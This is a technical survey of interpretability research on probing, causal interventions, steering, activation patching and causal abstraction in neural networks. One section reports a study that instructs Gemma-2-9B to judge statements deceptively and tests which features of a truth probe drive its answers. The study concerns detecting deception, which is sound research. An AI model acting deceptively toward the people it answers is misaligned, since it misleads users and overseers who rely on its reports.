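Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, try to separate what the network learned from what the probe learned. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million examples from a grid world. Each example contains a starting grid with a robot in it, the final grid, and the program of moves, turns and marker actions that leads from one to the other. The grids in between never appear in the text. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of unseen pairs of grids.

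Jin and Rinard probed for the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock at each step. To measure how much of the work the probe was doing itself, they wrote down a causal model of the data, in which the starting grid and the commands produce each later grid in turn. They then imagined a world in which the commands "turn right", "turn left" and "move" had swapped meanings, and computed the intermediate grids for that world instead. The part of the probe's accuracy that they credit to the language model is

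accuracy with true labels − accuracy with swapped labels

The language model stays the same, and only the probe is retrained. A probe that computes the labels without relying on what the model learned should learn either set equally well, because the swapped world is exactly as regular as the real one. This improves on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, whose random labels can be harder to learn than real ones for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

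The difference was positive for every probe, including linear ones, but much smaller than the raw accuracy. For grids six to ten steps into a program, the largest probe was right about 51% of the time, and the language model accounted for about 15 points of that. For earlier and later steps, accuracy rose to about 58%, but the language model accounted for only about 7 points.

The training text showed grids only at steps six to ten, where complete programs ended. At other steps, several sets of rules fit the text equally well. For example, the robot could jump to a random place and jump back on the next command. But probes trained on steps six to ten and scored on the other steps did better with the true labels, so the model's representations extended beyond what its training data determined.

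The method needs a different world that could have produced the text. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that such a world is hard to come up with for something like parts of speech, since it is not clear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### Belief states and advance predictions

In all these cases researchers chose a property and then looked for it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead started from a theory of what any good predictor should track, and derived a shape from it before looking inside the network.

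Their training data came from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows how the machine works but cannot see its state can still assign a probability to each state. This set of probabilities, η, is called a belief state. On seeing token x, the observer updates it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine, starting in a given state, emits x and moves to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

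One machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the first token they see is 0, it could be the fixed 0 (probability 1/3) or the random bit (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). After rescaling, there is a 2/3 chance that the fixed 1 comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is 1, the observer knows that the random bit is next. 0 and 1 are then equally likely, as they were at the start, but the belief state is different because the observer now knows that a 0 will follow the random bit. The theory predicts that a transformer will keep such distinctions even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

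Mess3 is a machine with three hidden states. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from the final layer's 64 numbers to the belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fit was poor early in training and improved later. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also fit the rest well. When they fitted the map to belief states shuffled among the inputs, the mapped activations collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

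The fractal adds less evidence than it seems to, because the linear map is an ordinary linear probe whose labels are belief states. If the probe predicts those labels accurately for each input, plotting its predictions will produce the fractal. The improvement during training is better evidence than the picture, since the random-features result shows that untrained layers can make some properties decodable too.

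Predicting the structure in advance has an advantage over settling on a label later, because researchers cannot try one labelling after another, as they could with Othello. Such a prediction is most useful when a plausible rival theory predicts something different. For Mess3, distances between next-token predictions also match the geometry well, so the result is weak evidence for the theory over the simpler idea that the network represents only the next token. Another machine, RRXOR, separates the two explanations because many of its 36 belief states have identical next-token predictions. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions.

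Shai and colleagues needed a more flexible analysis for RRXOR. No single layer contained the geometry, and they found it only after joining the activations of all the layers. Their theory allows for this, since the final layer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next token, but it did not predict which layers would be needed. The prediction of a linear encoding could also have failed. They cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the RRXOR task without representing the belief states linearly.

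Knowing what a good predictor must end up representing does not show how a network computes it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their networks perform the belief update. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined intermediate activations of transformers trained on Mess3 and found a different fractal after the attention step. The predicted fractal appeared only in the final layer. The paper attributes the intermediate shape to how attention adds up weighted contributions from earlier tokens.

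### What a network extrapolates

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a trained network learns new tasks. They call their method an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes discussed so far, it does not examine activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. They argue that if a network has learned to represent Othello games as boards, it should extrapolate based on the board when it learns a new task from a few examples.

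For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled move sequences, and recorded its answers on other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores:

R-IB = P(same answer | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

Both scores are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network that gave the same answer to everything would score perfectly on R-IB and very poorly on D-IB. Both scores depend only on whether two sequences lead to the same board, so describing the discs as black and white or as mine and yours doesn't affect them.

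A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on R-IB, almost the same as one fine-tuned from random weights (0.708), but its D-IB was lower (0.624 against 0.843). This was partly because it tended to give the same answer to different boards with the same legal moves. D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs and 0.625 for pairs whose legal moves differed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network has only a weak bias towards the board and may rely on a coarser state that is enough to list legal moves.

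Other results in the same paper make it hard to believe that the board is absent from the network. The pretrained transformer judged whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for an untrained one. It was also better at comparing the top and bottom halves of the board (96.5% against 85.5%) and the edges (99.6% against 96.7%). Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better bias scores do better on these tasks, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). But they report these correlations without their signs. The three correlations with accuracy, recalculated from the published scores, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of the negative correlation.

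Failure to transfer can have other causes. Othello-GPT's activations contain traces of the order of moves as well as the board, and 100 examples may be too few for fine-tuning to determine which to use. Random labels are also an odd choice of task, because a network that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar answers to boards that differ by one disc, and D-IB penalises it for that. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that the board affects its predicted moves. Vafa and colleagues' scores instead measure whether a network uses the board when learning another task, which is arguably more useful to know for anybody who plans to fine-tune it.

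### Orbits without Newton's law

The orbit experiment is more damaging. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, the predictions were poor. After fine-tuning on thousands of systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, on the predicted strength of the force. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. The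 same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a likely cause in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a random initial embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring positions were unrelated at first. Even after training, a linear probe on the embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. With coordinates this imprecise, the network would have difficulty computing distances, let alone forces.

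Liu and colleagues gave new transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. With two positions, linear probes decoded the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the elliptical orbit with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. They call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The Keplerian network also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately.

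On this account, a network can fail a test for Newton's law because it has found another correct description of the same orbits. That seems plausible, but the probes alone do not establish it. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depends only on the planet's position. A layer that transforms the position might therefore make the force decodable even if the network never uses it. Two positions a known time apart also practically fix the whole orbit, so both networks have enough information for either description. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 reflects how easily a weighted sum can extract each description's quantities. Finding out whether either network calculates forces or fits ellipses would require changing those quantities inside it and seeing where it then predicts the planet will go.

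## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A network uses a property if its later processing depends on the part of the activations that carries the property, so that changing this part changes what the network does. Decodability does not guarantee use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to make this plain. It takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers

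h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃

which always equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁ or from h₃. The network uses h₃, because changing h₃ changes the output. It does not use h₁, which has no influence on the output at all. Someone who saw only the probes' scores could not tell these two cases apart.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for causal questions. For the earlier example of a model that refuses harmful requests, the levels look like this:

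| Level | Question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations h at this layer predict refusal y? | p(y given h), compared with p(y) |
| Intervention | Does setting h to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | p(y given do(h := h̃)), compared with p(y) |
| Counterfactual | Would this prompt, which got past the model, have met a refusal if h had been different? | y for this one prompt, with h replaced |

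A probe's accuracy shows that activations are associated with a property, but not that the network uses them. Showing use requires evidence about what happens when the activations are changed. For example, activations could predict refusal only because something earlier in the network affects both, in which case changing the activations would not affect refusal.

The counterfactual level is easier to reach for networks than for subjects such as medical patients, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one thing changed. Joshi and colleagues note that the harder part is deciding what to hold fixed. If a researcher removes a component to test whether it was necessary for the output, the result may depend on whether later components are allowed to change in response.

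In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They assigned levels to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure depends on how strongly a reader interprets those verbs.

### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If probes measure something that models rely on, models with better probe scores might be expected to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for grammar on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes recover a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The best known of these, the structural probe, is a matrix B fitted so that

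‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words and dᵢⱼ is the number of links between them in the tree. Its score is the share of links that it recovers. The researchers also trained a variant of this probe and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on.

They measured performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Across the 32 models, a structural probe score ten points higher went with BLiMP accuracy about 1.3 points higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.117). Accuracy showed no upward or downward trend with scores on the probe that predicts each word's parent. On subject–verb agreement, where a model would seem to need the link between subject and verb, higher structural probe scores went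 with slightly lower accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences from four difficult sets. For each pair, they checked whether the probe had found the link that matters, such as the one from a verb to its subject. The probe and the model were either both right or both wrong in only 40–60% of cases.

The exception was agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, where two of the three probes did predict accuracy (p = 0.019 and 0.002, corrected for the number of tests). Agarwal and colleagues suspect these correlations are spurious, because a control probe for similarity in word meaning correlated strongly with a different grammatical task. But when they added the control probe to the structural probe's regression for "herself" sentences, the slope barely changed (from 0.165 to 0.168), so the control does not explain that particular correlation.

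A syntax probe's score is evidently a poor way to predict which model has better grammar. The study does not show that the models ignore the structure the probes find, because all 32 could depend on it and differ in accuracy for other reasons. Also, 32 models is a small sample for detecting a modest effect. Finding out whether any one model uses the structure requires an intervention.

### Removing a property

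Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. They fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions the probe used, and fitted a new probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

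Deleting any directions from a layer might lower the network's accuracy, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave the network the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (The score is this high because the words were visible to BERT in this test.)

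| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

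Probes could easily decode phrase boundaries, but removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing each property, although six data points would hardly be enough to establish a correlation.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's last step. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. The effect is also weaker when the words are hidden, as they are during BERT's training. In that setting, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3%.

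The dependency result has a different problem. The procedure deleted up to 738 directions from a layer with 768 dimensions, which left little information for BERT to use. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell to 4.7% after random removal but only to 8.7% after removing dependency labels. Random removal also did more damage than removing fine parts of speech. The method requires removing a property to do more damage than random removal, so neither result was evidence that BERT uses the property.

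They then tried two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the property. Each deleted only 41 directions for dependency labels. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, while random removal left it at about 94%. So BERT seems to use this information, but the apparent effect of losing it shrank from 85 points to 15 or 7. The effect also varied by part of speech. Removing coarse parts of speech by mean projection lowered accuracy by 68 points for determiners such as "the" and not at all for verbs.

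Random directions are a weak control here. On average, 41 random directions account for about 5% of the variance in a 768-dimensional layer, and directions that separate the labels probably account for more, so some of the extra damage could come from deleting more of the activation. A drop in accuracy also shows only that the network needed something in the deleted directions. Those directions may include properties that correlate with the chosen one, such as a word's position in the sentence.

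### Which parts of a truth probe matter

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used removal to analyze a single probe. They told Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to be deceptive when judging factual statements "True" or "False". An existing probe for truth ranked true statements above false ones 98% of the time.

They broke the probe's direction down with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the probe's reading is roughly

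w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The top 100 on the two lists had 12 features in common, where chance would give fewer than one. They then removed groups of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each, and averaged the results over five runs:

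| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answers more than the features the probe weighted most heavily, but changed the probe's reading less. A set of 54 such features flipped 27% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that many of the features a probe weights heavily affect its reading without driving the model's behaviour.

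The paper's title overstates these results. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use that direction. The group of 16 with the largest effect on both the answers and the probe was one the researchers had chosen from the probe's reading alone, without looking at the model's output. Judging a feature's importance from its weight alone failed, because a heavily weighted feature that is barely active contributes little to anything. The difference between features on both lists and those on the probe's list alone also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, on statements that the researchers had kept out of the ranking.

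Removing these features did not make the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, 90 answers flipped, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one layer of one model and does not show how the model produces a deceptive answer.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation:

h̃ = h + αv

One test is to add a direction v to the network's activations at a given layer. If the output shifts as intended, adding v at that layer influences the behaviour. The edits that changed a disc's owner in Othello-GPT worked this way. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that passes this test a control handle, and caution that it may mix several concepts or exploit shortcuts that the network does not normally take.

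*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sets a stricter standard for probing models that control robots from images and instructions. It calls a property weakly decodable if a probe works on inputs like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works when researchers change the input so that the property changes. To test steerability, the researchers push the activation along the probe's direction until the probe gives the reading it should give on the changed input. They then compare the model's behaviour after the push with its behaviour on the changed input. This is more informative than checking only whether behaviour changed, because a large enough push at almost any layer will change it in some way.

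Steering often fails to change a model's behavior even when a probe can decode the relevant property. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that probes could detect language models' errors on medical questions, but steering did not correct them. It also cites a similar gap in agents that use software tools, where a probe scored 99% and the model still failed to act. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a continuous range of directions while holding the side effects of steering constant, and found that the best direction for probing a concept was not the best for steering it.

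*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a simple explanation. Suppose C converts an activation into scores for the next token and is roughly linear. Then

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

and the effect of steering is C(v). If C(v) is close to zero, adding v does nothing, however well v separates the examples. On this account, failed steering is only weak evidence that the network does not use a property, because later layers might normally convert the property into a form that affects the output, and the added vector might not trigger that conversion.

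Changing a model's activations can also steer its behavior where a probe can't find the relevant information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task when researchers add them to its activations. The vectors often worked at layers where applying the model's own output step revealed nothing about the answer. A two-layer probe found the information in five of ten such cases.

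### Swapping activations between inputs

In an interchange intervention, researchers replace some of a network's activations with the values they take on another input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, researchers store one component's activation as a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then insert it as the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the swapped activation was sufficient to change the city, but it may not have been necessary, since other components might have the same effect.

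Swapping a whole component has an advantage over steering, because the component only takes values that the network really produces. But researchers often want to test a single direction v. If v has length 1, they patch from an input with activation h′ into one with activation h as follows:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

This changes only the activation's component along v. The new component and the unchanged rest of the activation can form a combination that no input produces.

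The network with three hidden numbers shows how this can mislead. Take x = 1 and x′ = 5, so that h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5), and patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the two activations along v is 4/√2, so

h_patched = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has changed the output from x to x′, exactly as patching h₃ would. Yet v contains no h₃. It combines h₁, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but is always zero in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 1. Patching along their sum uses the variation in h₁ to push h₂ away from zero.

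They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to". Earlier work had traced how the model completes these with "Mary". Attention components pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the MLP at layer 8 contributes very little. That MLP is a natural place for the effect because it computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output.

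Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to search for the direction that, when patched, best swaps the names' positions. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 0% means no change, and a reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
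| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP had a substantial effect, but most of it depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole layer had no such effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Every part of the stream is connected to something later, so for the first check the researchers removed the part of the direction that three important attention components ignore. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the trained layer.

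### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. They argue in part that h₃, the direction everyone accepts as correct, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The small network's output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so any direction at right angles to (0, 2, 1) is disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the way to 5.

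The 20% figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, moves the output all the way to 5. The remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, it moves the output 40% of the way, further than h₃ does. With or without rescaling, the test cannot pick out the right direction in this network, because the network has only one output number. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so different directions can leave different remainders.

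Their deeper argument is that the same network has more than one accurate description. Let s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and d = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Then

y = √2 s − √2 d + h₃

which in a normal run equals x − x + x. In these coordinates, s is a genuine copy of the input whose effect d always cancels. Patching s alone breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the small network can be redescribed in this way. They reply that in GPT-2 it would mean mixing activations across components that do different jobs, and that nearly perfect cancellation in layer after layer seems unlikely.

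Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they regard a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that a single component that moves the preference halfway is important, because a few such components together would flip the answer. In another experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably point out that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

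Both groups agree that the MLP contributes almost nothing to tracking the names' positions. Wu and colleagues are right that the arithmetic of the small network doesn't favour any one set of coordinates. The result with random weights is harder for them to answer, because if the search succeeds in a layer that has learned nothing, its success in a trained layer is no evidence that training put a variable there. The direction does control the output, but that doesn't mean the network uses it in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything a token position passes on to later layers has to go through it.

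### States the network never reaches

In normal runs the small network's hidden numbers always have the form (x, 0, x), so it never reaches the patched state (3, 2, 1). According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many common intervention methods produce activations outside a network's normal range, and some experiments multiply features by up to 15. The paper calls such a departure harmless when it does not affect the computation being studied, and pernicious when it triggers behaviour that would not normally occur.

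Researchers can estimate how unusual an activation a is by comparing it with a sample from normal runs. If the sample has mean μ and covariance Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

which measures distance from the mean relative to the normal spread in each direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation when D is above 2. It labels the flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise.

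Unless the distance D is rescaled, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every ordinary activation in a layer of 768 numbers. For normally distributed activations, D is typically about the square root of the number of dimensions, which is about 28 for such a layer. Using effect size to identify pernicious patches is also questionable, because a patch that correctly changes an important variable should have a large effect too.

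*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests such detectors by adding pathways to a real model. The pathways do nothing on the benchmark's normal prompts, so any intervention that works by activating them is pernicious by construction. Researchers can therefore score a detector against known answers.

### Backup routes and null results

An intervention can have no effect even when the network uses what was changed, because another part of the network may make up for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, across a million tokens of ordinary text. It found self-repair for many heads in later layers, in models of various sizes and families.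 The repair was usually incomplete, so disabling a head still had a small effect, but this effect was less than what the head had been contributing.

Some of this apparent repair may be the loss of an opposing effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that components often partly offset each other in the intact network. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and head B responds to A's output by subtracting 1. Disabling A removes both contributions, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. Another head seems to have replaced a third of A's contribution, but B has only stopped subtracting 1. A true backup that added nothing before and 1 afterwards would produce the same fall of 2. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to measure what the other head contributed before they disabled A.

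The replacement value also matters. Researchers often disable a component by setting its output to zero or to its average, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows that either value can lie outside the component's normal range. The network may then be reacting to an unusual input.

Backup routes cannot explain why BERT predicted words just as well without phrase-boundary information, because Elazar and colleagues removed that information immediately before the word-prediction step, where no later layers could compensate. Backup routes are a more plausible explanation when an edit in the middle of a network has no effect. Researchers can test for them by also disabling the suspected backups and seeing whether the edit then has an effect.

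## Mapping a network onto an algorithm

An intervention can show that a network uses a property without showing what the network does with it. To claim that a network runs a particular algorithm, researchers have to match the algorithm's variables with parts of the network, then check that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Causal abstraction formally defines such a match.

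Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain this mapping with a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. If one pair is two diamonds and the other is two smiling faces, the answer is yes, because the objects match within each pair. The answer is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it, and some researchers argued that neural networks could not learn to do it in a general way.

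One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables, each of which is true or false:

B₁ = (x₁ equals x₂)

B₂ = (x₃ equals x₄)

answer = (B₁ equals B₂)

Suppose τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

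for every intervention i in some agreed set. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and making it on the algorithm. The set includes doing nothing, so the network and the algorithm must also agree in ordinary runs.

### An equality network worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with hand-picked weights that meets this definition. Its first layer computes

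h = (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃))

so h₁ and h₂ are the positive and negative parts of x₁ − x₂, and h₃ and h₄ do the same for x₃ − x₄. Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, which are the sizes of the two differences. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The last weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no. If both pairs match, p and q are zero and so is y. If only the second pair matches, y is 0.01p, which is above zero. If neither matches, the subtracted term normally outweighs the other and y is zero again. (It fails to do so when one difference is more than 199 times the other. The algorithm in the paper takes only 0s and 1s as inputs, so this can't happen there.)

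The natural guess is that h₁ and h₂ together hold B₁, which is true when they are equal. An interchange intervention tests this by copying both from a run on another input:

| Run | First layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 5, 1) | (2, 0, 4, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| (2, 2, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 0.04 | No |
| (3, 1, 5, 1) with h₁ and h₂ from (2, 2, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 0.04 | No |

In the algorithm, this swap turns B₁ from false to true and leaves B₂ false, so the answer should flip from yes to no, and it does. But the two inputs share their second pair, so the swap just reproduces the other input's first layer. Copying h₁ and h₂ from (2, 2, 7, 7) is a harder test. Both inputs give 0 when run normally, but the swapped run gives 0.04, as the algorithm predicts.

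Copying h₁ alone does not work, because h₁ and h₂ represent B₁ jointly. On (1, 3, 5, 1) the first layer is (0, 2, 4, 0), and putting that h₁ into the run on (3, 1, 5, 1) gives (0, 0, 4, 0). This changes the answer to no, but the algorithm predicts no change because B₁ is false for both inputs.

### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. When Atticus Geiger and others trained a network on the equality task, they could not find groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, but they did find a match after rotating the layer's activations.

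To see how a rotation can help, suppose a network stores two quantities, a and b, in two neurons:

h₁ = (a − b)/√2 and h₂ = (a + b)/√2

Each neuron's activation mixes a and b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them, since (h₁ + h₂)/√2 equals a and (h₂ − h₁)/√2 equals b. A researcher can change a without changing b by adding the same amount to h₁ and h₂.

A rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function φ that re-expresses activations in coordinates meant to correspond to the algorithm's variables. The map has to be reversible so that researchers can swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back into activations the network can process.

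Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others proposed in 2024, learns the map from examples. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, say B₁, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that will stand for B₁. Starting with a random rotation, she runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. She rotates both activations at the chosen layer, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. She also runs the algorithm on the base with B₁ set to its value for the source. If the two outputs differ, gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. She repeats this over many pairs without changing the network's weights.

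The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps)

measured on pairs that played no part in the training. On a task with yes-or-no answers, guessing would score about 50%.

As in training a probe, the researcher supplies the right answers, and a flexible enough map might produce them while relying little on what the network computes.

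Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested how much the choice of map affects the result. They trained a small network on the equality task until it was right more than 99% of the time, then searched for B₁ and B₂ at each of its three layers. Matching the variables directly to neurons generally worked worst. With rotations, IIA dropped substantially at the last layer, which might suggest that the network had already combined the two comparisons. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. So the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map the researchers allowed.

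### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter and colleagues also prove a theorem about maps with no restriction except that they are reversible. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some activation that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
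4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

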